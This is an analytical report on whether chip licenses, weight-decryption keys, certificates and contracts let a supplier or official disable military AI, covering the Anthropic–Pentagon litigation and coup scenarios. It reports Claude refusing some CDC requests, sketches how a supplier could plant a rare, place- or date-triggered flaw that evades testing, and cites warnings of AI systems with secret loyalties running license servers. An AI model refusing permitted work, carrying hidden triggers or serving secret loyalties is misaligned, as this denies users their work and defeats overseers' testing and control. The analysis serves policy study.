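| Links between units | Certificates or radio keys | The army or an equipment supplier | Contact with other units | In use for radios and data links; little is public about groups of drones |
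| Cloud account | A login or a contract | The cloud operator or the model's supplier | Everyone's access to the model | In use |

### Offline licensing for AI chips

Offline licensing is a proposal to make AI chips stop working unless they have a license from a regulator. The license is a small file that somebody can bring to the chip, so the chip needs no network connection. A smuggled chip would soon use up its last license and stop working. Researchers designed offline licensing to enforce export controls and limit the development of dangerous AI models, not to control weapons.

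Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a simple version that runs in the chip's firmware, the low-level software that its maker supplies:

1. The regulator signs a license containing the chip's ID number, a license number and a compute allowance. The allowance is a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10^15 of them.

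2. When the chip starts, it first confirms that its maker signed the firmware. It then looks in its memory for an unused license. The signature must match the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. The ID must be the chip's own, the license number must be higher than any the chip has used before, and the allowance must be a sensible amount.

3. If no license passes, the chip reports an error, asks for more licenses and refuses to compute anything.

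4. If one passes, the chip records its number, so that nobody can use it again, and adds the allowance to a counter.

5. The counter falls as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another license, as it did at startup.

At two billion cycles a second, the allowance in the example would last just under six days. The license has no expiry date, so setting back the chip's clock does not extend it, and a license left unused for years still works.

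An air-gapped chip has no connection to outside networks, but its owner can email the chip's ID number to the regulator and get license files back. Petrie suggested giving each chip enough licenses to avoid constant paperwork, but few enough that the regulator could still halt it in an emergency by withholding renewal.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving the license check from the firmware into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small "security blocks" would each control an essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and each would keep its own usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To get more, a block generates a random number, the owner passes it to the authorizer, and the authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number. An owner can't save licenses for use after a restart, because the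 block has not yet generated the numbers they would have to match.

Petrie chose this arrangement over a shutdown command because no "off" signal can reliably reach a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. An army's chips would often fit that description.

### Allowances counted in use

A license that permits a fixed amount of use runs out sooner on a busier chip. For example, a license for 720 hours at full load lasts 30 days on a chip running at full load around the clock, and 120 days on a chip running at a quarter load. If both licenses start on the same day and the regulator doesn't renew them, the busier chip stops 90 days before the other. In an army, the chips that stop first would probably be the ones the commander needs most.

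An allowance of hours, unlike a fixed expiry date, lets the owner delay the cutoff by using the system less. An army that has 360 hours left and expects no more can use them up in 15 days at full load or ration them over 60 days at a quarter load.

This arithmetic assumes a meter that counts work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several things a chip could count, including arithmetic operations, energy, data moved to memory and elapsed time. Petrie preferred clock cycles because they come closest to measuring how long a chip has been in use. If the meter counts clock cycles, an idle chip left switched on may use up its allowance almost as fast as a busy one.

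In the 2024 design, the chip loses the rest of its current license when it loses power. If someone starts a 720-hour license, runs a one-hour job and then switches the chip off, the other 719 hours are lost. To keep them, the chip would need memory that it can rewrite but its owner cannot.

The chip also doesn't have to stop completely when the allowance runs out. O'Gara and colleagues point out that it could run at reduced capacity or lose only one function, such as fast memory transfers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a variant in which chips would send regular reports and lose some functions if no confirmation of receipt arrived in time. An issuer could then restrict a chip by not acknowledging its reports.

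### Who would sign, and how well the lock would hold

Petrie thought that regulators should decide on licenses and that chipmakers should at most distribute them, because a chipmaker might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which calls a license requirement for general use "effectively a remote off-switch", considers two ways for several regulators to share the decision. If a signature from any one of three governments is enough, an army loses its chips only when all three refuse, but if all three must sign, any one of them can disable the chips by refusing. The paper also suggests that an unlicensed chip might keep a basic set of safe functions, though for a chip in a weapon, somebody would have to decide whether navigation is one of them.

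Petrie acknowledged weaknesses in the firmware version. Someone with expensive equipment and physical access to the chip might defeat it. A flaw in one firmware release could leave every chip that still runs it open to attack. Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could sign unlimited licenses, and an owner could stockpile genuine ones before a dispute. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, rate the firmware version's resistance to tampering as low.

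The hardware version should be much harder to defeat, since an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the chip. But it is designed mainly to resist a secret private project with about a billion dollars, trying to unlock 10,000 chips or more. Petrie treats resisting a government that attacks the chips openly as a more ambitious goal. An army trying to regain the use of its own chips would be that kind of opponent, and might need to unlock only a few hundred.

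The hardware version also poses risks to legitimate owners. A faulty block could stop an approved chip. If somebody destroyed every copy of the authorizer's keys, the chips would stop permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places. Licenses should last for days, to leave time to restore a broken connection or deliver new licenses by hand. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could use such a mechanism against American chips everywhere, including those in military systems.

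No company is known to sell an AI chip that stops working without a regulator's license. The nearest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which sells licenses that unlock extra functions on a processor. It is a precedent for licensing some of a chip's functions, but not for stopping the whole chip. NVIDIA says in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches".

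American lawmakers have concentrated on finding smuggled chips. In November 2026 the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips, was one of three such bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A House version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), specifies that nothing in it directs the government to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch". It also leaves out chips inside the United States and chips not meant for AI data centers, which would exclude most chips in drones.

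### The key to the weights

A supplier that sends model weights to someone else's computer can encrypt them and release the key only after checking the computer through remote attestation. The computer's hardware signs a report of the software it has loaded, and a chain of certificates links that signature to the chip's maker. *Amulet* (2025) describes a design in which a device must pass this check before it receives the key to its encrypted model.

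A key that decrypts a model's weights usually has no expiry date, so the supplier's control depends on how often the device has to request the key. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that even in NVIDIA's protected chips, the weights sit unencrypted in the chip's memory while the model runs. A supplier that stops releasing keys therefore doesn't interrupt a running model, but the model may not load again after a restart.

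Hardware that could create this dependence is already on sale. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists NVIDIA's H100 chips with confidential computing switched on at Microsoft's and Google's clouds. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the newer Blackwell chips release the keys for their encrypted connections only after the whole attestation chain passes. An expired certificate in that chain could presumably block a restart even if the model's supplier was willing to help.

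*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes these services as collaborations between chipmakers and cloud operators. An army using one might therefore depend on the chipmaker, the cloud operator and the model's supplier. The protection slows a small language model by less than 7% and a large one hardly at all, so speed is little reason to avoid it. Customers buy it for secrecy, and any power to disable a system is a side effect.

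Some designs leave the supplier with no key to withhold. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), the device derives the key itself from a secret that only a protected part of its processor can read. *Tessera* (2026) still relies on the developer to deliver each model's key, encrypted so that only one particular device can open it, but the device should not need to request it again.

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe *model locking*, a proposal in which chips would encrypt a model's weights during training so that nobody could use the model elsewhere until a third party granted a key. They cite an estimate that this would take one to five years of further research.

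### The software and the model file

The clearest commercial examples of expiry are in the software that runs the model. NVIDIA's license can stop AI programs within a day of the last renewal, and Microsoft's offline license probably lasts about a year. Removing the date check might not be enough to keep Microsoft's software running, because the license file is also a decryption key.

A signature on the model file is less likely to stop a system from running. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) computes a digest of the model's weights once at startup. The digest is a short string that changes if any weight changes, and anyone who wants to know which model is running compares it with the expected one. A digest has no date, so the same file will still pass in ten years unless the device also checks a signing certificate against the current date.

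The signature matters more when the model changes. If an army retrains its model to recognize a new enemy vehicle, the new file has a new digest, and the device will reject it until someone signs it. If only the supplier can do that, the army can keep using its old model but cannot load the retrained one without the supplier.

### Links between units, and the cloud account

Certificates and radio keys control which units can communicate with each other, but the model can run without them. A supplier that issues the certificates could therefore cut units off from one another while every model kept running.

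A cloud account involves the most parties. The operator controls the login and the machines, and the model's supplier controls whether the operator may offer the model. Logins can expire within hours and contracts after a year or more, but an operator whose own staff run the data center can close the account without waiting for either to expire. Withholding renewal therefore adds little to a company's power while it controls the machines, and matters more once it has handed them over.

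### A language model on a classified cloud

This case and the drone case after it are hypothetical. An army uses a language model to summarize intelligence reports and draft plans. The model runs on 50 servers in a classified data center with no internet connection. Government staff operate the servers, and a private company supplied the model.

- **Chip.** Today's chips need no license, so nobody can refuse one. Suppose that future chips come with 720-hour allowances that count work, and that the army loads one on each chip on 1 April. At a quarter load, half is left on 31 May, enough to last until 30 July. War breaks out that day, the staff use the model around the clock, and the allowance runs out on 15 June. With the 2025 hardware design, each chip would also have to send about ten kilobytes of random numbers out through the data center's air gap for every round of licenses. Petrie concedes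 that this may raise fears of leaks.

- **Key to the weights.** The supplier cannot reach the data center, so any key service must be inside it. If the government controls that service, the supplier has nothing to withhold. If the service needs a credential from the supplier and that credential lapses, the servers keep running until they restart. Technicians who restart five servers a day for updates would lose the whole model in ten days. They could postpone the updates, but a power failure would stop all 50 servers at once.

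- **Software.** An on-site license server might have years left on its own license.

- **Model file.** The servers compare a digest at startup, which involves no date.

- **Links.** The army issues the certificates for its own analysts' computers and can renew them.

- **Account.** Government staff manage the logins. If the company's staff ran the data center instead, the company could end access the same day.

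When the government holds the machines, the key service is the layer where a supplier could most plausibly stop this model with present technology, but whether the supplier could do so depends on who controls a single server.

### Twelve drones out of contact

Twelve drones operate from a forward base that has no outside contact for 20 days. Each drone flies twice a day. An onboard model detects vehicles in the camera's images, and the drones share these detections with one another.

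- **Chip.** With the 2024 licensing design, every flight would use up a license, however short the flight, because the unused allowance disappears when the drone switches off. The group would need 480 licenses for the 20 days. The chip also has to record each used license permanently, and Petrie guessed that existing chips might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. A chip with 100 spare bits that used one per license would be finished after 50 days of flying. The 2025 design would be worse, because every restart requires a fresh answer from the authorizer. The drones would land on the first day and not take off again. An authorizer at the base would solve this, but then the base would control renewal.

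- **Key to the weights.** If each drone derives its own key, nobody can withhold it. The drawback is that an enemy who captures a working drone may be able to run the model, even without being able to copy it.

- **Software.** A license file that lasts a year covers the 20 days unless it happens to expire during them.

- **Model file.** The drone checks a digest at startup and needs no outside help.

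- **Links.** Suppose the drones' certificates all expire at midnight on day 10 and the drones fail closed. On day 11 they reject one another's messages, but each can still fly and recognize vehicles.

- **Account.** The drones need one only to fetch updates before they leave.

Losing the links makes the drones somewhat less effective. Suppose the 12 drones normally divide a search area into 12 sections as they fly. If they can't communicate and each picks a section at random, the chance that all of them miss a given section is (11/12)^12, or about 35%, so they search only about 65% of the area on average. The base can avoid most of this loss by assigning the sections before takeoff, but it can't arrange in advance for one drone to take over when another is shot down.

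A designer who needs the drones to fly for 20 days without contact has to remove or postpone almost every dependence on the list, which also takes away the issuer's power to stop them during those 20 days.

### What a commander could still do

If the language model stops, the staff can read the reports themselves or switch to another model, but switching can be slow. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic in February 2026, and by September about 90% of its classified AI work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Emil Michael, the official in charge, said relying on a single model had been a mistake. In October, Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement (*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026).

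The old model could stay in use during those seven months while staff prepared the new one, so that figure doesn't measure how long an army would be without AI. After a sudden expiry, the army would have no model to use in the meantime unless it had a second one ready. Falling back on worse tools could also slow work considerably. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Anthropic's Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, though that is one person's impression and probably doesn't apply to every task.

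If the model on a drone stops working, a pilot may be able to fly the drone by radio while somebody watches the images. That takes more people and a working radio link. An army that bought autonomous drones because the enemy jams its radios would have to send the drones along preset routes or leave them on the ground.

If the links between units fail, the models keep working but the commander loses control of them. The 12 drones could finish their search, but the commander could not redirect them and might not learn what they had found until they landed. With armed drones, the commander might be unable to call off an attack. Whether the drones turn back or continue depends on what their designers programmed them to do when contact fails. An issuer that tried to stop an armed unit by letting its link certificates lapse could make matters worse, since the weapons might continue to follow their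 last orders.

If the system loses only its updates, the commander still has the same drones, links and language model on the first day. The drones get worse at recognizing targets as the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage, much as the F-35's mission data becomes outdated when the enemy moves its radars. No warning appears on a screen, so the commander may not find out until a vehicle that the drones missed opens fire.

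## The dispute over whether Anthropic could disable the Pentagon's AI

When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in February 2026, one of its stated fears was that the company might disable its language model, Claude, during a war. Anthropic sued in two courts. The lawsuits have produced the fullest public record so far on whether a supplier can stop an AI model that an armed force is already using, including the Pentagon's fears, the company's technical evidence and the government's reply.

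### Two forbidden uses and a four-page memorandum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall it asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the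 restrictions. Anthropic refused and objected that the threats were contradictory because they treated the company as a danger and Claude as essential. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, supplied the technical argument in a four-page memorandum on 2 March, three days after Hegseth's announcement. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also wrote that the model might "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors that the Pentagon could not see.

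The memorandum also relied on Anthropic's conduct. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and quotes Michael as having "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

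Michael later added that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. A commander would have good reason to dislike that arrangement, but the call would have been a request for permission under a contract, and Claude would have kept running even if no one at Anthropic answered.

### What Anthropic could do to an installed model

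Anthropic answered with a declaration from its head of public sector work, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The district court called the company's evidence on this point "unrebutted". It came to this:

- Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors and has no other role in deploying it on Pentagon systems.
- A deployed model is static. It does not change or degrade by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down.
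- Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model the way a company patches ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one.
- The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it for use. Anthropic answers their questions but does not run or supervise the tests.
- Anthropic cannot see what Pentagon users type. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores requests for risk, but the company cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot interfere with the model.

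This evidence undercuts Michael's account of drift. A language model uses its weights to answer questions but does not change them in doing so, so the installed file is the same in December as it was in June. The model's answers may be less useful by then because the world has changed, but Anthropic has not added any new data to it.

The evidence also means that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two disputed restrictions. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic could not have blocked it through the usage policy and might never have found out. It could have complained, sued or refused to supply the next model.

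Ramasamy works for Anthropic, so the declaration would deserve some caution on its own, but other evidence supports it. The Pentagon had the model on its own systems, had mentioned an audit for malicious software, and had strong reason to show the judge any backdoor it found, yet it did not claim to have found anything. Its lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. That concession is stronger evidence than the declaration, though it does not establish how risky such models are in general.

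All of this mainly addresses the fear of a kill switch. The court's summary of the evidence mentions no license, key or certificate that Anthropic has to renew. If Claude Gov had needed a new license every 90 days, saying that Anthropic could not shut it down would have been misleading, though a careful lawyer might still have argued that letting a license lapse is not the same as shutting the model down. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier both whether it can stop the model and whether the model will stop if the supplier does nothing. The buyer should ask the cloud operator the same questions, because it controls other layers of the system.

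### The California ruling

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, after a July hearing that Parloff (2026) followed. The designation in that case rested on section 3252 of the military procurement code, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read the law as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She found no articulable reason to suspect that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its model.

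The government's conduct made the fear harder to believe. Hegseth had proposed to compel Anthropic to supply the model. On 4 March, two days after calling the company hostile, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Government agencies later worked with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. Lin concluded that the administration had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The ruling left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another company.

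Lin dealt with future models only briefly. The Pentagon did not dispute that it controls when it deploys a new Claude model, so Lin reasoned that a flaw in a later version was not an emergency and could not excuse acting without notice. Lin also observed that many defense suppliers could add unwanted functions to an update without detection. This helped Anthropic because it meant the company posed no special danger, but it also suggests that the risk extends to other defense software.

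In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that had sided with the government, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an important supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a fair point about planning, because a commander who doesn't know whether the supplier will object next month may avoid relying on the model even if the model never stops working. But the Pentagon could remove that uncertainty by not buying from the supplier, which Lin allowed.

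### The D.C. Circuit and the model "trapped in amber"

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to that designation go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one.

The 2018 law is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its use, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the law does not require a bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why".

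In the majority's view, Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. The D.C. Circuit noted that these had stopped Claude more than once from doing tasks that government users requested. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. The district court found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing suggested malice. The two courts' descriptions can both be true, because a trained refusal denies a user a function whatever the reason for it. But the refusal is present from the day of delivery, so the user can discover it in testing.

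Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no backdoor or remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Even if Anthropic cannot alter the present version, the Pentagon will need another one. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor.

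Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law's list of dangerous acts includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" and ends with "manipulate". Henderson reasoned that "manipulate" should therefore also mean something subversive and deceptive, and should not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) likewise criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

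| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose acts count | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Which acts count | Sabotage and other covert subversion | Any manipulation that denies or disrupts use |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Future versions | The Pentagon decides when to install them | The Pentagon needs them, and Anthropic shapes them |
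| Outcome | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

The courts disagreed much less about the engineering than their rulings suggest. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, and its reported answer to the kill switch point did not depend on finding that a kill switch existed. Neither ruling is good evidence that Anthropic could have stopped Claude during an operation.

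The appeals court's ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and the request was still undecided on 20 November. That day, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) expected the full court to grant the request, because that court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

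### Power over this version and power over the next

According to the evidence in the California case, a version of Claude already installed on the Pentagon's servers would keep working unchanged even if Anthropic wanted to interfere with it. Anthropic would have control only over later versions, and it could use that control in three ways.

Anthropic could refuse to deliver a new version of its model. The Pentagon would keep the old version and fall behind anyone with a newer model. Anthropic would not have to break into anything or deceive anyone, and it might not owe the Pentagon a new version unless a contract required it.

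Anthropic could deliver a version with restrictions trained into it, such as a refusal to select targets. The Pentagon's tests should catch this easily, because the testers can ask the model to do the work they need. They could then reject the new version and keep the old one, so Anthropic would again have leverage over upgrades but not over the current system.

Anthropic could also hide a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances. This is the most dangerous possibility and the hardest to catch by testing. If a flaw affects one request in a million, a test with 10,000 requests has only about a 1% chance of revealing it, so passing the test doesn't rule the flaw out. A force that makes 500,000 requests a day would then meet the flaw every two days on average. A saboteur could make the flaw even harder to find by tying it to a particular place name or date. Nobody in either case produced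 evidence that Anthropic had done anything like this, and Lin noted that the government had not countered Anthropic's evidence that the tests were adequate.

The amber argument is right that an army can't use the same model forever. But it doesn't support Michael's fear that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, because the Pentagon would not have to install a new version during the fighting. It is a good argument for having a second supplier, and it applies to every AI supplier, including those that agree to all lawful uses, since they too train each new model and could change their minds.

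The Pentagon's case is stronger where contractors are involved. A company that builds Claude into a planning tool may replace the model on its own schedule, and the Pentagon might not learn of every change. The D.C. Circuit specifically mentioned contractors' use of Claude. The district court answered that ordinary procurement rules already seem to deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael's memorandum had not raised the issue.

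### Does an aging model resemble an expired one?

Withholding the next version of a model is closer to ending support than to letting a license expire. An expired license stops a working system on a known date, but an aging model can still do everything it could before, even as the work gets harder or the enemy's tools improve. A model without a renewable credential fails the first of the four conditions for withheld renewal, because nothing expires and the model keeps running.

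How much this matters depends on how long the army needs to find a replacement. In early March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, a deadline that fell at the start of September. The transition that Vincent described was still not quite complete that month, about seven months after the original break.

An army that needs seven months to replace a supplier's model would have a working model throughout if the supplier only stopped releasing new ones. Suppliers' release schedules vary, but if this one normally released a model every four months, a figure used purely for illustration, and stopped right after a release, the army would have the latest model for four months and be one version behind for the last three. If the supplier stopped just before a release, the army would be one version behind for four months and two versions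 behind for three. If the army instead depended on a 90-day license renewed on the day of the break, its model would work for about three months and then it would have none for four.

Aging is also a poor weapon because the supplier can't choose when it takes effect. A license lapses on a date the supplier knows, but a model becomes outdated only as rivals improve, and how long that takes varies by task. An old model may summarize intelligence reports almost as well as ever but do badly at defending a network against attackers who use newer models.

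A hostile supplier might have made the transition much harder. Anthropic promised on 5 March to keep providing its models so that troops would not lose important tools during major combat operations. It had already offered several times to help with a handover. Trump had threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful during the phase-out.

The six months also show how much the Pentagon valued Claude. It had called the model an unacceptable risk but still wanted Anthropic to supply it for up to that long. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction to the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Officials may never have really feared a sudden shutdown, or they may have feared one but thought that losing Claude immediately would be worse. The second would be a reasonable choice for a military at war, but a supplier with an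 expiring license would have the most leverage over a customer in that position.

### What an irrevocable license can do

A buyer can try to solve the problem by contract. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing agency, issued a draft clause for AI contracts that would have given the government an irrevocable license. A June draft pulled that provision back.

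An irrevocable license in a contract is a legal right to use something, while the licenses that stop drones and software are signed files that a machine checks. An army could hold the legal right forever and still lose the use of a system when its license file expired, because the machine would check only the file.

The legal right still prevents the supplier from ending the army's permission because of a quarrel, and it would give the government a strong defense if the supplier sued over continued use. According to the California evidence, the supplier has no technical way to stop Claude Gov. For a model like that, the legal right may be nearly all the protection the army needs for the present version.

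A supplier's promise not to revoke credentials protects an army much less if those credentials expire, because the supplier can keep the promise and still let the last one run out. The army needs a promise to renew and a way to enforce it before the system stops.

Courts may be too slow for that. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for emergency relief on 11 March 2026, and the court refused 28 days later, on 8 April. It took 200 days to decide the whole case. Suppose the army with 200 drones renews their 30-day licenses every 10 days, 20 drones a day, and its supplier stops signing on the day the army goes to court. The army would lose 20 drones a day after day 20 and have 40 still flying after 28 days. A judge can sometimes act within days, and Lin issued a preliminary injunction well before the final ruling. But the Clearinghouse records that the D.C. Circuit was reluctant to manage how the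 Pentagon secured vital AI technology during an active conflict. That reluctance favored the Pentagon in this case. An army that wanted a court to order a supplier to sign licenses in wartime would be asking for more intervention, though judges might be more willing to intervene at an army's request.

A contract could address the technical lapse directly by requiring the supplier to deliver software with no expiry date or give the army its own signing key. It could also require the supplier to leave a stock of future licenses with a trusted third party, who would release them if the supplier failed to renew. The army would have to test these arrangements before it needed them.

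None of these terms would produce the next version of a model. A contract can require a supplier to deliver new models for five years, but it is hard to make a reluctant company train a good one, and a court would struggle to tell whether a disappointing model resulted from poor effort or an honest attempt.

Suppliers also have reasons to resist an irrevocable license. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and could not enforce its two restrictions technically, so its contract was its only protection against uses it considered unsafe. An irrevocable license for all lawful uses would have removed that protection for every model it had already delivered. For the Pentagon, that is the purpose of such a license, because it believes elected officials and commanders, not a company, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Amodei had publicly agreed that the Pentagon, not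 private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic wanted the right to decide what it would sell, and it kept that right but lost the contract.

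## Whether control of renewal gives control of an armed force

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether a company could disrupt a military operation. Control of renewal could also matter in a struggle for power inside a country. In a coup, whoever signs the army's licenses could let those of rival units lapse. The argument that this would give the signer control of the armed force has four premises:

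1. Units need renewal to fight.
2. A small group controls renewal.
3. Licenses lapse faster than units can find a workaround.
4. The group can refuse renewal to some units and not to others.

If all four hold, the group can disarm its rivals or threaten to. This is less than full control, because a lapsed license can keep a brigade from fighting but cannot make it attack anyone. To order an attack, the group would still need armed units of its own, or a threat strong enough to make commanders obey.

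### How much fighting strength depends on renewal

Suppose an army has ten equal brigades, two of which support a coup, and the plotters withhold license renewal from the other eight. Let s be the share of each brigade's fighting strength that comes from equipment with expiring licenses. The eight brigades then have a strength of 8 × (1 − s), against 2 for the plotters, and the sides are equal when s is three quarters. If four brigades support the coup, the comparison is 6 × (1 − s) against 4, and the sides are equal when s is one third. Fighting strength doesn't add up this neatly, but the calculation suggests that withholding renewal would help a conspiracy with wide support much more than a small one.

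Probably far less than 75% of a present-day army depends on renewal. Rifles, artillery and most vehicles work without a license, and an expired GPS or radio key disables only one function, not the whole weapon. Radio keys may still matter a lot in a coup, because brigades that can't talk to one another may fail to organize any resistance, though their commanders could try to reach one another by telephone.

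Advanced AI could raise the share, s. The summary of *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, points out that even dictators now depend on other people to stay in power, partly because military force requires soldiers. The full report warns that leaders could replace those people with an AI workforce loyal only to them. An army made up mostly of autonomous drones would not have soldiers who could pick up rifles when the drones stopped working. Its s would be close to 100%, and one brigade with valid licenses could face nine that had almost no working weapons. The first premise, though weak for present armies, could therefore become strong for future ones.

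### Who would have to join the plot

A very small group can grant renewals, because signing them takes only one key and one computer. Withholding renewals can take more people, because everyone able to sign has to refuse. If six officers each have a signing key that a fleet of drones accepts, plotters who want to disable the fleet need all six, since one loyal officer could renew every drone. If a server renews licenses automatically, the plotters may need only the administrator who can remove drones from its list.

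Replacing the administrator with an AI system could further reduce the number of people a plot needs. Davidson and colleagues also warn of AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect. If a system secretly loyal to the plotters ran the license server, they would not have to persuade a human administrator or risk being reported by one.

Armies may also centralize renewal for ordinary reasons. The Pentagon plans to bring the US military's scattered drone efforts under one new headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the officials in charge want Congress to discuss special authorities for it. Without legislation, according to their memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command is meant to field cheap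 drones quickly, and Vincent's account mentions no control over licenses or keys. But if the services' drones ever need renewal, the headquarters would be a convenient place for a shared license server, which would make it easier to disable all the drones at once than if each service ran its own.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. This seems to cover withholding renewal, since an expired license prevents use. However, agencies may comply through a contract clause, which could leave the company with the technical ability to withhold renewal.

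The order doesn't restrict officials. If the equipment still needs renewal, the power to refuse it passes from the supplier to the government. *AI-enabled coups* names heads of state and military officials, along with leaders of advanced AI projects, as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup.

### A coup that lasts two days

Suppose plotters plan to seize the capital on 1 March and expect to win or lose within two days. The rival brigades have 200 drones with 30-day licenses. Each drone renews every 10 days, so its license always has at least 20 days left. If the issuer stops signing on 1 March, the first drones stop on 21 March, long after the coup has succeeded or failed.

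To ground the whole fleet by 1 March, the issuer would have to stop signing on 30 January. Twenty renewals would fail each day from then on, and by 8 February every drone would have missed one. From 19 February, more drones would be grounded each day. The commanders might not have time to remove the license check, since three specialists needed two months to get past the locks on the Polish trains. But they would have time to ask why nobody was signing, and a plot is much easier to stop if its targets learn of it before the whole fleet is grounded.

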